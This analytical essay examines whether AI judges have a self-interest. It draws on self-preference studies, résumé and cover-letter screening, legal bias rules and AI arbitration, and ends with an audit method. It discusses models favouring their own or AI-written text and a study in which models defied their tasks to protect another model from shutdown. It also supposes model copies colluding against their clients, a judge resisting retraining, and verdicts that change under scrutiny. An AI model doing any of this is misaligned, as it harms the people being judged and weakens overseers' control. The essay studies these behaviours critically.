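Premise 1 infers an interest from a pattern of verdicts, whereas Davis, *Commentary On Taking a Position of Influence*, uses an interest to explain unreliable judgment. A professional can fail in competence, by not knowing what the job requires, or in independence, when pressures or loyalties make a competent person less reliable. Either failure can produce a biased pattern of verdicts, but only a failure of independence involves an interest.

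Suppose a mathematics teacher makes the same mistake when she solves a problem and when she marks it. She will always mark her own wrong answer correct, which favours her for a reason other than merit, but she would do the same for a pupil who made that mistake. Much of the self-preference that researchers have measured in models is of this kind. When Roytburg and colleagues controlled for such mistakes, only about a tenth of the original effect remained.

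*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* gives another example in its re-analysis of an experiment by Tan and colleagues. Four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved by a search and one written by a model. On the study's measure of bias towards the model-written passage, the models averaged 0.595 for passages they had written, 0.555 for those by a model from the same family and 0.393 for those by unrelated models. This pattern could come from shared answers rather than a preference for a model's own writing or its family's. A passage written by a model reflects the answers that model would already give, so the model may later rely on the passage only because it matches those answers. Related models probably share many of the same answers.

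The best repair to premise 1 is to require that the judge favour its own work over equally flawed work by others, which excludes the teacher. Another option is to broaden the idea of a conflict of interest. *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment* (Schwab, 2019) does this by defining it through the threat to good judgment "in the broadest terms". A definition broad enough to include the teacher would support the sensible rule that she should not mark her own paper. But an "interest" would then be little more than a source of error, and we could find one in a model without learning anything about what the model was trying to achieve.

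### Bending over backwards

Premise 2 is true of some models on some tasks, but not of language models in general. All five models that judged product listings preferred the AI-written ones far more often than people did, and each of the eight models that judged medical answers ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them. But nine of the 20 judges that Yang and colleagues tested favoured other models' answers over their own, and an AI authorship label lowers a verdict more often than it raises it.

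A defender might reply that a judge can have an interest and still mark itself down. Davis discusses a researcher on a committee that is considering her own proposal. She leaves the room when it comes up but still judges its rivals. She may give her own work the benefit of the doubt without knowing it, or try so hard to be fair that she treats the rivals too leniently. Davis concludes, "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve."

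This reply needs a test, because otherwise any verdict would count as evidence of self-interest. A judge can overcorrect only if it can identify its own work, so overcorrection should disappear when researchers hide who wrote what. In the medical study, judges favoured their own answers slightly less when they could see the names. The direction fits overcorrection, but the difference is far too small to explain why some judges consistently prefer other models' work.

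### The prose of her own school

A judge might admire the prose taught at her old school, which puts the conclusion first and keeps sentences short. When she reads unsigned briefs, those by her fellow graduates seem clearer to her, so they win more often than they should. Has she been loyal to her school?

It could help to see what happens when a lawyer from another school learns the style and a graduate gives it up. If the outsider now gains the advantage and the graduate loses it, the judge cares about the prose. She acquired the taste at her school, but it isn't loyalty to the school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about desires. Even if we first learned to care about others because it served us, we may now want their good and not our own.

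When models judge unlabelled text, their partiality mostly seems to reflect a taste for certain styles rather than loyalty to their own writing. Claude's preference for its own programs vanished when researchers removed the programs' surface style, and judges favoured smaller models trained on the judges' answers even though they could not recognise those models. The experiments on products, abstracts and films point the same way. If models were loyal to their own writing, the model with the strongest preference for a text should usually be the one that wrote it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* checked this for five writers on all three kinds of item, 15 cases in all. The writer had the strongest preference in four of them, and chance alone would produce about three.

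If only graduates of the school write in a certain style, a loyal judge could use it to identify them, perhaps without admitting it to herself. But a signature would identify them more reliably, so she should favour her school even more when the briefs are signed. In Popov's filename experiment, GPT favoured its own family's prose when the filename was neutral, yet it gave lower scores to texts with AI names than to the same texts with human names. GPT, at least, does not seem to use style to find fellow AIs.

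The evidence on computer code is less clear. Judges were more lenient towards faulty programs that they identified as their own, but they may have identified the programs as their own because they had missed the faults.

### A judge with someone else's name

Suppose that a judge has lost her memory. A clerk tells her that she is Judge Ortiz, and she immediately finds Ortiz's past rulings wiser than Judge Lind's. The next morning the clerk corrects himself and says that she is Lind, and within hours she thinks more highly of Lind.

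Models behaved much like this when Lehr and colleagues assigned them true and false identities. The preference also seems to depend on how fully a model takes on the identity. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash its true identity, it scored 0.769 against Claude and 0.810 against GPT for linking the name Gemini with words such as "I" and "mine" (0.5 would mean no link either way). When they told it that it was Claude, its score against Claude fell to 0.043, and its preference between the two names reversed. When they told it that it was GPT, its score against GPT fell only to 0.444, and it had no clear favourite, as if it had only partly taken on the new identity.

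There was no prose to judge in these tests, so style can't explain the results, and premise 3 holds for them. It is harder to say whether they show self-interest. Ordinary self-interest depends on beliefs about what is one's own. A woman who picks up the wrong coat and guards the wallet in it is acting out of self-interest, because she thinks the wallet is hers. One could say that the judge with no memory is merely defending a name, since an interest that switches to someone else overnight seems to belong to nobody. But she may be as consistent as the woman with the coat, since she always favours whoever she believes she is.

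That is a good reply for the judge, who has a body and a future to look after under either name. But in the models, the only constant these tests reveal is a link between "me" and "good". Adams's term "egotism" describes this better than "self-interest". He uses it for a person's opinion of themselves and reserves "egoism" for their aims. Conceit and arrogance are tendencies to judge in certain ways, not forms of desire, even if a desire sometimes causes them. A model shows egotism when it rates a medical chatbot as safer because the chatbot runs on the model's supposed namesake. Showing egoism would require evidence that the model was trying to bring something about.

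People's judgments also shift with an assigned role. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five difficult hypothetical accounting cases. Although nobody gained anything from approving the company's accounts, auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor.

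In two further experiments, people advised the buyer or the seller of a company and then privately estimated its value. In one, they earned a bonus if their estimate was close to that of impartial experts. The private estimates were still biased towards the side they had advised, and Moore and colleagues infer that people believed their own biased figures. A person can therefore sincerely hold a preference that follows an assigned role, even if it serves none of their lasting interests.

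### Paying for the outcome

An agent shows that it has an aim by giving something up for it. In the word-pairing tests, the model gave up nothing by favouring a name, and such associations need not affect decisions. Lehr and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but did not systematically favour men when choosing people for those jobs. Their own advice experiments did find an effect on ratings, but a model gives up nothing by adding a fifth of a point to a score.

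When Yujiao Chen let agents keep points for themselves, the favouritism caused by a group label alone shrank, and when agents did give up points, they mostly seemed to be copying or repaying others. The peer-preservation study is better evidence for premise 4, because its models went against their assigned tasks. But they did so to protect another model, which suggests loyalty or a dislike of causing harm. Claude was also more willing to share resources with agents labelled "Claude", but this evidence has the same limitation, since another agent received the resources.

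Psychologists have faced a similar problem with people, and their solution might work here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Batson and colleagues tested whether people who feel empathy help for the other person's sake or to relieve their own distress. They gave some participants an easy way to escape the distress without helping. These participants helped just as much as the others, which suggests that relief was not their aim.

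Suppose a model judge keeps voting for its own medical answer. Its aim may be to get the advice in that answer to the patient, or to have its own answer win. Researchers could separate these aims by letting the judge copy the advice into the rival answer before voting. If its aim is to get the advice to the patient, it should then be willing to let the rival win. If it still voted for its own answer, even when each such vote lowered its score on some other task, its aim would seem to be to have its own answer win. No experiment on self-preference has included such a test.

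The evidence for the premises also comes from different models doing different tasks. The strongest evidence for premise 2 comes from studies of product listings and medical answers, for premise 3 from studies that assigned identities to GPT-4o and Gemini, and for premise 4 from studies of agents that protected other models from shutdown. The conclusion would follow only if at least one model satisfied all the premises in the same kind of decision, and no study has found such a model.

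### Two copies on opposite sides

It is also unclear what the "self" in a model's self-interest would be. Suppose one copy of a model argues for a tenant, another argues for the landlord, and a third decides the case. If the self is the single running copy, the judge has no reason to prefer either advocate. If it is the model that all three share, the judge still has no reason to prefer one, because a copy of that model wins either way. A bias towards the model's own prose would also cancel out, because both sides write in the same style.

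If the landlord replaced his copy with a human lawyer, the bias could return and the judge might favour the tenant, whose brief is in the familiar style. So a judge could look fair in a test where copies argue against each other, but we couldn't tell from that test how it treats people.

The copies could also show a shared interest by colluding as advocates. They might drag out the dispute, or agree on a settlement that requires both parties to use the model for all their future dealings, which would hurt their clients and bring the model more work. A preference for familiar prose could not explain such collusion, so it would be better evidence of self-interest than a biased verdict. It would not be conclusive, though, because two copies might collude without caring about the model they share. Kundu and colleagues found that many models cooperate more with similar players, apparently to raise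 their own scores.

If the prompt tells the judge that it and the landlord's advocate are Claude and that the tenant's advocate is GPT, the judge might then lean towards the landlord, even though all three are still copies of one model. In the resource-sharing tests, Claude responded to the other agent's label, not to its actual model. If the judge did the same, it would be favouring a name, and whoever wrote the prompt would have decided which side benefited.

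### Why the loser may not care

A tenant who loses an unfair case may not care about the judge's motive. Suppose that two arbitrators each decide 1,000 disputes and each wrongly rule against 50 people who wrote their own statements. One arbitrator wants to promote a company that sells writing software, and the other likes polished prose. Learning the arbitrator's motive gives none of the 50 people back what they were owed. On this view, a bias can have the same effect as an interest, because it deprives the same people of the same things.

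The ethics of conflicts of interest partly supports this. Davis's definition requires only a situation that makes error more likely, even if no one has acted badly or reached a wrong verdict. The definition is practical because people are poor judges of their own motives. A rule that required proof of a corrupt motive would miss people like those who gave biased private estimates and believed them.

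Some definitions of partiality depend on what guides the judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Brad Hooker's view that someone fails to apply a rule impartially only if partiality sometimes guides them and this conflicts with the distinctions that the rule treats as pivotal. On this view, a judge who sincerely looks for the stronger argument but mistakes polish for strength might count as impartial. That may describe her character fairly, but the tenant still loses the flat because of her mistake.

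A judge can also have no interests and still be unfair. The same encyclopedia entry describes an ideal observer, proposed by the philosopher Firth in 1952, who has no particular interests and feels no emotions. A model whose only bias is toward familiar prose could meet both conditions and still rule against the tenant. Firth's observer also knows all the relevant facts, but a real judge has to work them out from the briefs.

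### What motive changes

The claim that motive is irrelevant is most convincing for verdicts a judge has already given. Motive matters more for what the judge will do next, especially how it will respond when someone tries to remove the bias.

A judge who likes plain prose has no particular reason to hide her taste, and the hospital director with the wrong figures would willingly publish them. But the sister on the grants committee knows that others would object to her reason for voting as she did, so she has a motive to invent a better one and to behave well when somebody is checking. An incomplete explanation isn't proof of concealment, because people and models can both be unaware of what influenced them. It would be stronger evidence if a model changed its verdicts or reasons depending on whether it expected anyone to check them.

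Motive also affects how a judge responds to correction. A judge with a mistaken belief should change her mind when shown evidence. A judge with a taste for a certain style may not, but she can still accept a rule against rewarding style, even if she applies it badly. A judge with an interest in the outcome has reason to oppose the rule itself. Lehr and colleagues told models to be neutral, and the bias hardly changed, but the models may have been unable to comply, like the people who gave biased estimates despite a bonus for accuracy. In Guey and Bougault's experiment, models accepted most valid corrections to their own drafts and rejected them no more often than outside judges did. Neither result suggests that the models were defending an interest.

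Finally, an interest can give a judge a reason to seek power. A judge who wants her own side to win has reason to want more cases and a say in who appoints the other judges, while the cookery judge has no obvious reason to want more competitions to judge. Writers on AI safety have long argued that an advanced AI with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running, since it could not otherwise achieve the goal. Lehr and colleagues suggest that a model which already associates itself with "good" might start out with a bias towards its own operation, well before it can plan this way. Their experiments do not test this, and a model can associate its name with pleasant words without planning to protect itself.

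A judge could seek power for reasons other than self-interest. She might come to believe that her school's prose shows clear thinking and that badly written briefs are ruining the law. She could then campaign for more cases and resist every attempt to retrain her, all while feeling selfless. Butler would not call this self-love, because she wants good prose to prevail. But she would still be harder to correct than a colleague who shares her taste and doesn't want to spread it.

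## Consequences for allocating goods and judging disputes

Whatever the reason for a model's bias, people lose the same interviews and lawsuits. How many people lose out depends on how large the bias is, how scarce the places are and how many decisions the same model makes. Researchers have come closest to measuring this in hiring, where applicants now use models to write their applications and employers use them to screen candidates.

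### Résumés

Xu and colleagues used 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before AI writing was common. They removed each résumé's opening summary and had nine models each write a replacement from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, shown in random order without the rest of the résumé, and picked the stronger candidate.

After controls for quality, the larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This is not how often they chose their own summary but the gap between two probabilities,

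gap = e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

where β is the advantage a summary gains from being the judge's own, after adjustment for other features of the text. GPT-4o's β was 2.305. Given two summaries that were otherwise alike on those features, it would pick its own 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time, a gap of 82 points. Small models had much weaker preferences, and the smallest had none.

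A gap of 67 to 82 points means a model picks its own version in about 83% to 91% of pairs. That is close to the 77% to 95% of pairs in which models chose GPT-4's product listings over human ones. The two results are roughly comparable because both come from forced choices between a human-written and an AI-written description of the same thing.

The quality controls are weaker than they look. The main one adjusts for features that software can measure, such as length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. But a model given the whole résumé can add facts the applicant left out of the summary. In one of the study's examples, the applicant's summary mentions a friendly attitude and a wish to work in customer service, and GPT-4-turbo's version adds a degree, a second language and high customer ratings. These facts are a good reason to prefer GPT-4-turbo's version when a screener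 is given only the summaries, and measures of overlap probably don't capture all of that advantage.

Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people to judge some of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries, even where people thought the human-written one was better. However, the people had the full résumé and chose the summary that represented it better, while the models chose the stronger candidate. These choices can differ because a modest summary can represent a résumé well and still make the candidate look weaker.

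The best check is a second version of the experiment, in which the models only polished the human summary and were told not to add or remove information. The published coefficients imply the following gaps.

| Judge | New summary, written from the résumé | Human summary, polished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 points | 49 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 points | 69 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 points | 47 points |
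| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 points | 64 points |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 points | 63 points |

I would rely on the second column. The preference it shows may still not be pure bias, because polishing can make a summary clearer, but extra facts should explain much less of it.

Most of the advantage over human writers seems to come from a preference for AI prose (AI–AI bias), so "self-preference" is a misleading name for it. When the rival summary came from another model, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by only 12 to 16 points, Llama showed little preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. An applicant could therefore probably have gained much of the advantage by using a model other than the screener's.

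### From preferences to interviews

To estimate how the preference would affect applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each run, a model read ten summaries, five written by people and five it had written for the same people, and picked four for interview. An impartial screener would pick two of each on average. Depending on the occupation, the AI-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in business jobs such as sales and accounting. If "60% more likely" is a ratio, the AI-written summaries would take about 2.5 of the four places. Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues use "more likely" for a difference between two rates, which would make the split more uneven.

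These gains are simulated, and real applicants don't compete against a second version of themselves. The screener also saw only the summaries, which probably exaggerates the effect, since an employer's system would normally read the whole résumé.

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested how much the rest of the application matters. Eleven models wrote cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job, and nine of those models scored the letters out of ten. When the judges saw only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and Llama 3.1 8B's scored 0.53 points below it. When the judges also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points.

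Even small differences can change who gets an interview. Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 stronger candidates for each job letters by one model and the 25 weaker candidates letters by another, then took the top 25 overall. In the worst pairing, where the stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, about 1.8 more of the stronger candidates lost their places than when everyone used the same model. Adding letters from a single model already displaced about two of the 25, so the mismatch nearly doubled the number.

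The study measured the scores but reconstructed the competitions from them. The judges most rewarded letters that closely matched the job advertisement, which an employer might reasonably want. Still, the candidates were the same whoever wrote their letters, and a strong candidate rejected because of the letter has no way of learning that. Pagan and colleagues expect people who write their own letters to do worse than anyone in the study, but they included no human-written letters.

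### A small bonus and a short list

Suppose that 1,000 equally able applicants compete for 100 places. Half send AI-written applications and half write their own. Scores in both halves follow the same normal distribution. The screener then adds a quarter of a standard deviation to the score of every AI-written application.

Let t be the pass mark, measured in standard deviations above the average human-written application, and let Φ(x) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The pass mark has to fill exactly 100 places:

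500 · [1 − Φ(t)] + 500 · [1 − Φ(t − 0.25)] = 100

This gives t ≈ 1.42. About 12.2% of the AI-written applications and 7.8% of the others pass, so the AI-written half gets 61 places and the other half gets 39. Without the bonus, each half would get 50.

A bonus of this size is hard to see in individual comparisons. If you pick one application at random from each half, the AI-written one scores higher 57% of the time. The bonus matters more on a shortlist because few applicants score near the top, so a small shift in scores greatly changes the share of AI-written applications there.

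| Places | AI-written half | Human-written half | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 275 | 225 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 61 | 39 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

The quarter of a standard deviation is an assumption for the example, not an estimate from either hiring study. The arithmetic applies equally to grants, school places and flats, but the harm there is inferred. The harm from pro-AI bias in dividing money between fields is also inferred. Researchers have measured models overestimating AI salaries and degree numbers, but have not shown that a model in charge of a research budget would give AI projects too much.

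### One screener for every employer

The same 1,000 people might apply to ten employers, each with 100 places. If human recruiters screen the applications, some may like polished prose and others may distrust it. Suppose that five employers give AI-written applications the quarter-point bonus and five give it to human-written ones, and that luck is independent from one employer to the next. An applicant in either half then has a 12.2% chance at five employers and a 7.8% chance at the other five. The chance of at least one interview is

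1 − (0.878⁵ × 0.922⁵) ≈ 65%

for both halves. Every recruiter is biased, but the biases cancel over the ten applications.

If all ten employers use the same model and it favours AI prose, their biases no longer cancel. If chance affects each employer's decision independently, 73% of applicants with AI-written applications get at least one interview, compared with 56% of the others.

An applicant's luck may also not be independent across employers, because a model that reads the same application ten times may give it nearly the same score each time. In the extreme case, the same 100 people get an interview at all ten employers and the other 900 get none. The total number of interviews doesn't change, and 61% still go to the AI-written half, but only 100 people get any interview, compared with about 650 under the mixed recruiters.

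One widely used model is more worrying than many people with biases of similar size, mainly because its decisions are correlated. An applicant who meets a prejudiced recruiter can apply elsewhere, but that doesn't help if the next employer uses the same screener. Human recruiters lose this advantage if most of those in a country share a prejudice against the same group, because their decisions are then correlated too.

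Agreement between screeners is good when their judgments are correct. In the example, every applicant is equally able, so any agreement about whom to reject is a shared error. In practice, some agreement would reflect real differences between applicants.

Using models from different companies might help less than expected. In the study by Pagan and colleagues, the average correlation between two judges' rankings of the eleven writers was 0.63 when they saw only the letters. It fell to 0.27 when they also saw the CVs, so different models would make more varied errors in that setting. Each model's scores were also stable, varying by no more than half a point on average when it judged the same application again. The study measured these figures, but the effect on a whole job market is an inference, because nobody has followed real applicants across employers that share a model.

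### The price of writing like a model

If screeners reward AI-written prose, people have to use AI to compete on equal terms. Laurito and colleagues argue that the cost of access to AI could become a "tax" on fair participation in the market. Applicants would pay it to keep the screener from marking them down, not to become better at the job.

One objection is that the disadvantage for people who don't use AI will disappear as they learn to use it. Companies offer free chatbots, and a model can write a cover letter in seconds. If all 1,000 applicants in the example use one, everyone gets the bonus, the pass mark rises by a quarter of a standard deviation, and each half gets 50 places again.

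I think this reply is right for many ordinary applications, but it fails in several situations.

Applicants who use cheap models may not get the full bonus. In the cover-letter study, the two models that applicants could run for free on their own computers came last, with win rates of 42% and 36% against the other writers when the judges also saw the CV. People without a subscription can also use the free versions of commercial chatbots, so Pagan and colleagues overstate the problem somewhat when they treat this result as a penalty on people who can't afford one. But if the model judges like best requires payment, poorer applicants are still at a disadvantage, and richer applicants can also pay to try several models.

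Applicants may not know which model to use for their letter, because they rarely know what the employer's system reads or which model it runs on. GPT-4o-mini's letters, for example, were among the favourites when judges saw only the letter, but slightly below average when judges also saw the CV.

Some people cannot or should not use a model. A school may forbid it, a patient may not want to put medical records into a chatbot, and someone who writes well may object to sending a machine's words under their own name. An employer might also ask applicants to declare AI help. Models often judge text less favorably when it is labeled as AI-written, so applicants could be marked down for using a tool that the screening model's bias toward AI text had pushed them to use.

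Companies may also limit access to their best models. Laurito and colleagues describe a future in which only the AI agents taking part in the market have full use of these models. People competing with those agents couldn't buy the same access at any price.

Universal access to AI also has a drawback, because employers use application letters to judge applicants. Pagan and colleagues cite Galdin and Silbert's analysis of Freelancer.com, which found that widespread AI writing made applications less informative and led employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often. Equal access can therefore remove the unfairness between people who use AI and people who don't, but it can also make it harder for able people to stand out.

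### No one may judge their own cause

A dispute usually has two sides and one decision, so a bias that would only move an option a few places on a shortlist can decide the outcome. Legal systems have long had rules for judges who might favour one side. English law, for example, distinguishes two such rules.

The older rule is that no one may judge their own case. It disqualifies a judge who is a party or has a stake in the outcome, however honest. In 1852 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won. The judges who set it aside did not believe the shares had influenced him.

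A judge's stake in a case need not be financial. In 1998 the House of Lords ruled that the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet had no immunity from extradition. It then set aside that decision because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, chaired a charity closely linked to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. He stood to gain no money, but he was helping to run an organisation that shared one side's cause.

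The second rule covers judges who have no such stake but might still appear biased. Under the test from *Porter v Magill* (2001), a judge must withdraw if a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. Nobody has to prove that the judge was biased, which would usually be impossible. The observer, though, knows the relevant facts and does not share a litigant's suspicions.

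Courts wrote these rules for people, and I apply them to models by analogy. They are useful here because neither requires us to decide whether a model has interests.

### A brief by the judge's own model

A builder sues a client over an unpaid bill. The model that will decide the case wrote the builder's brief, and the client wrote her own.

The model is not a party and has no identifiable stake in the builder's success, so the rule against judging one's own cause does not obviously apply. The closest human comparison is a lawyer who drafts the builder's brief and then judges the case. She would have to withdraw, partly because she has already committed to one side's arguments. The model may have no memory of the brief, but if it treated an argument as sound when writing, it will probably do the same when judging.

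Much of the self-preference that researchers have measured comes from error rather than partiality, but such error can still disadvantage the client, because only the builder has the model's help. If the builder's brief contains a mistake that the model tends to make, the judge may miss it, which would favour the builder just as partiality would.

An informed observer would also know that some models favour their own answers and others favour their rivals'. Unless someone had tested this model on legal briefs, I think the observer would see a real possibility of bias. But none of the experiments used legal briefs, so the harm to the client is an inference.

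If both sides used the same model, neither would have an advantage in style, but shared errors would still be a problem. If the model overlooks a defence that would have won the client's case, that defence may be missing from both briefs and from the judgment.

### A person against an AI agent

A customer disputes a charge, and the company leaves the argument to its AI agent. A model then decides between them.

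The agent's prose may give it an advantage, as AI prose did in the product and résumé experiments. But models often score a text lower when it is labelled as AI-written, and in the resource-sharing experiments they did not favour AIs over recipients they firmly believed were human. The judge might therefore lean towards the agent if it sees only the text, and towards the customer if it also sees who wrote it. No study has tested a dispute of this kind, so even the direction of the bias is uncertain.

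Human judges favour their own groups in some courts. The economists Moses Shayo and Asaf Zussman studied cases from 2000 to 2004 in Israeli small claims courts, where Arab and Jewish judges received cases effectively at random. A claim was about 17 to 20 percentage points more likely to succeed when the judge and the plaintiff shared an ethnicity. The bias was stronger in courts that had more terrorism nearby in the previous year.

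This figure measures something different from the gap of 41 to 59 points between models and people in choosing GPT-4's product listings. The listings described identical products, so the choice could depend only on the prose. In a court claim, the facts and the law limit what a biased judge can do. A fair comparison would randomly assign the same set of real disputes to judges from the same model family as one side's agent or from a different family, then compare how often that side wins.

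Despite the risk of in-group bias, the law does not disqualify judges merely for sharing a group with a party. In *Locabail* (1999), the English Court of Appeal could not imagine a sound objection to a judge based on ethnic origin, religion or gender. If such objections succeeded, few judges could hear any case. By the same reasoning, the customer could not object to a judge merely because it is an AI.

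The comparison has limits, though. A court system can appoint judges from many groups, so that no community always faces judges from another one, but a platform that runs every case through one model has no such variety. Also, the real party is the company, not its AI agent. The company chose an agent whose prose the judge may like, so this case is more like the builder's than a conflict between two ethnic groups.

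### The developer as a party

In the third and clearest case, an author sues a model's developer, and that model is to decide the claim. The developer trained the model, can change it, and profits if it rules in the developer's favor, so letting it decide would come close to letting the developer judge its own case.

Showing that the model has no loyalty to its developer would not help the developer. Lord Cottenham's shares disqualified him although nobody thought he was influenced, and a developer controls its model much more directly than a shareholder controls a canal company. The evidence on loyalty is mixed anyway. Anthropic's models usually recommended Claude, but Google's models did not consistently favour Google's products. Applying any of this to a lawsuit is an inference.

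A rival company's model would not obviously be a better judge, since its developer might gain from the first company's defeat. In a dispute about whether AI companies must pay authors for training data, every major developer would have a stake in the answer. The law allows a judge with a conflict of interest to hear a case if every possible judge has the same conflict. In 1980, for instance, the US Supreme Court heard a case about federal judges' pay because every federal judge had an interest in it. That exception would not justify using a model here, because a human judge could take the case.

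### The same appeal for a model and 31 judges

A biased model could still be fairer than the person it replaces. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges who had decided the same simulated appeal in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. The judges had to uphold or reverse the conviction of a military commander who had supplied an army that committed war crimes.

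The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant. The precedent supported either the conviction or its reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His character had no bearing on the legal question, which was whether the aid had to be specifically directed at the crimes.

Where the case law supported the conviction, the published figures imply these results.

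| Who decided | Upheld, sympathetic defendant | Upheld, unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |

The judges seem to have favored the sympathetic defendant, although none of their written reasons mentioned sympathy. GPT-4o followed the case law and ignored the defendant's character. Law students had done much the same, so Posner and Saran ask whether GPT-4o was a better judge or only a more literal one. Judges sometimes depart from precedent because its result seems unjust, and not everyone considers that a fault.

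The comparison is rough. The 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case, so each percentage for them comes from a handful of people. GPT-4o's figures come from 25 runs per version, which measure how stable the model is but not how a population of judges would behave. GPT-4o also worked from its own summaries of the long trial judgment and the precedent, because the full texts exceeded its length limit. A check with other models largely confirmed the result.

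This is experimental evidence that a model can resist an irrelevant influence that sways experienced judges. It doesn't show that the model is impartial between human and AI prose, because the experiment never varied who wrote the briefs. If a court replaced a judge who favours remorseful defendants with a model that favours polished submissions, whether this was an improvement would depend on how large each bias was in the same cases.

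### Choosing the model that decides

Models can also differ in which party they tend to favour, even without any pro-AI bias. In *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* (Wolters Kluwer), Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean describe a test on 99 real disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Given the same files and instructions, ChatGPT 5.5 found for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. Claude's total was closer to that of the human jurors who had originally decided the cases.

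A newer version of Claude, Opus 4.8, reached a different result from the older version in 11 of the 99 cases, and ten of those changes favoured the company. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 to a card that had been dormant for years. The older version judged the case for fraud to be strong because the company had produced no evidence that the customer had authorised the payment. The newer version also judged the company's defence to be weak, but held that the customer had not proved the claim.

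The newer version may have applied the burden of proof more correctly, but the test has no independent standard for checking this. The result is still a measured example of correlated change. If a platform's only model becomes stricter after an update, every later customer with the same kind of claim faces the stricter standard, whereas a human juror who becomes stricter affects only the cases that juror hears.

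It also lets companies influence disputes in advance. A company that knows how the models lean could name the most favourable one as judge in its contracts. Ast, George and Dean all work for or help to supervise Kleros, which sells dispute resolution by panels of jurors, so they have an interest in showing that single judges are unreliable. The risk they describe is still plausible, although they have no example of a company doing this.

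### AI in arbitration

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have someone decide it privately instead of going to court. The American Arbitration Association, one of the main American providers, already uses AI to prepare decisions. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), an "AI Arbitrator" makes a preliminary decision and drafts the award, with reasons and any damages. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite the draft and must sign the final version. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the service handles commercial and construction cases with two parties and no oral hearing, and both parties have to opt in.

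The rules apply something like the test of apparent bias to the human arbitrator, who must disclose anything that might reasonably raise doubts about their impartiality, including personal interests and past relationships with the parties. If a party objects on such grounds, the association removes the arbitrator and the AI appoints another. But the rules don't require the association to tell the parties anything similar about the AI, such as which model it uses, who developed it or whether it resembles the model that drafted one side's submission. The AI also makes the first appointment, so it always selects the person who will review its work.

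In the builder's case, these rules would therefore apply to a human arbitrator who had once worked for the builder but not to a model that had written the builder's brief. The client can correct the AI's summaries of her claims and evidence before the human arbitrator reads them, which gives her some protection against a misreading. But she never sees the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so she can't tell whether the draft favoured the builder or how much of it the arbitrator changed.

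No evidence shows that this service has favoured AI-written submissions, and the human arbitrator may well correct a biased draft. Any harm is inferred from experiments on other tasks. But reviewers can rely too heavily on a draft. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitration award because of overreliance on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect it when the text contains no obvious errors.

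## Detecting and correcting the partiality

A client who thinks an AI-drafted award favoured the other side can learn little from the award itself, because one verdict rarely reveals what produced it. Running the case again, perhaps with one name changed, can reveal much more. A model that keeps no memory between runs can decide the same dispute afresh hundreds of times, whereas a human judge would remember her first decision.

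### A rerun audit

Suppose a platform uses a model to settle disputes between customers and companies, and wants to know whether the model favours AI-written statements. It could test for this as follows.

1. Collect past disputes, including some easy ones, and have several experts agree on who should have won each.
2. Run every dispute several times with nothing changed, to see how much the verdicts vary by chance.
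3. Swap the order of the two statements, and use both orders in every later step.
4. Change only the authorship label, so that the same statement comes from a person, from another company's model or from the judge's own model.
5. Remove the labels and change only the prose. The judge's own model rewords one party's statement, then a model from another family does the same, and a person checks that the facts have not changed.
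6. Give the unlabelled files to a group of people and to models from other families.

Step 4 measures the effect of labels. If the judge's own rewording does better than the other model's in step 5, that suggests self-preference. If both rewordings do better than the original, and by a wider margin with the judge than with the people in step 6, the judge has a general preference for AI prose.

Reruns can detect a bias with far fewer cases than a study of human judges would need. Suppose the platform has 400 disputes, and labelling the company's statement as AI-written turns 30 verdicts against the company and 10 in its favour, a net change of five percentage points. If the label had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time. If each dispute could be decided only once, with the label on half of them, the standard error of the difference would be about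 five points, so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

Easy disputes, in which one answer is much better than the other, help catch judges that only seem fair. Llama 3.2 3B showed near-zero self-preference in the test by Yang and colleagues, but it picked the better answer in these disputes only 51% of the time. Kimi K2 Thinking, a far larger model, also scored 51%.

Most of the audit is cheap. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human scores would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. But people still have to do the first and last steps, which supply the standard of merit that the prose comparison requires.

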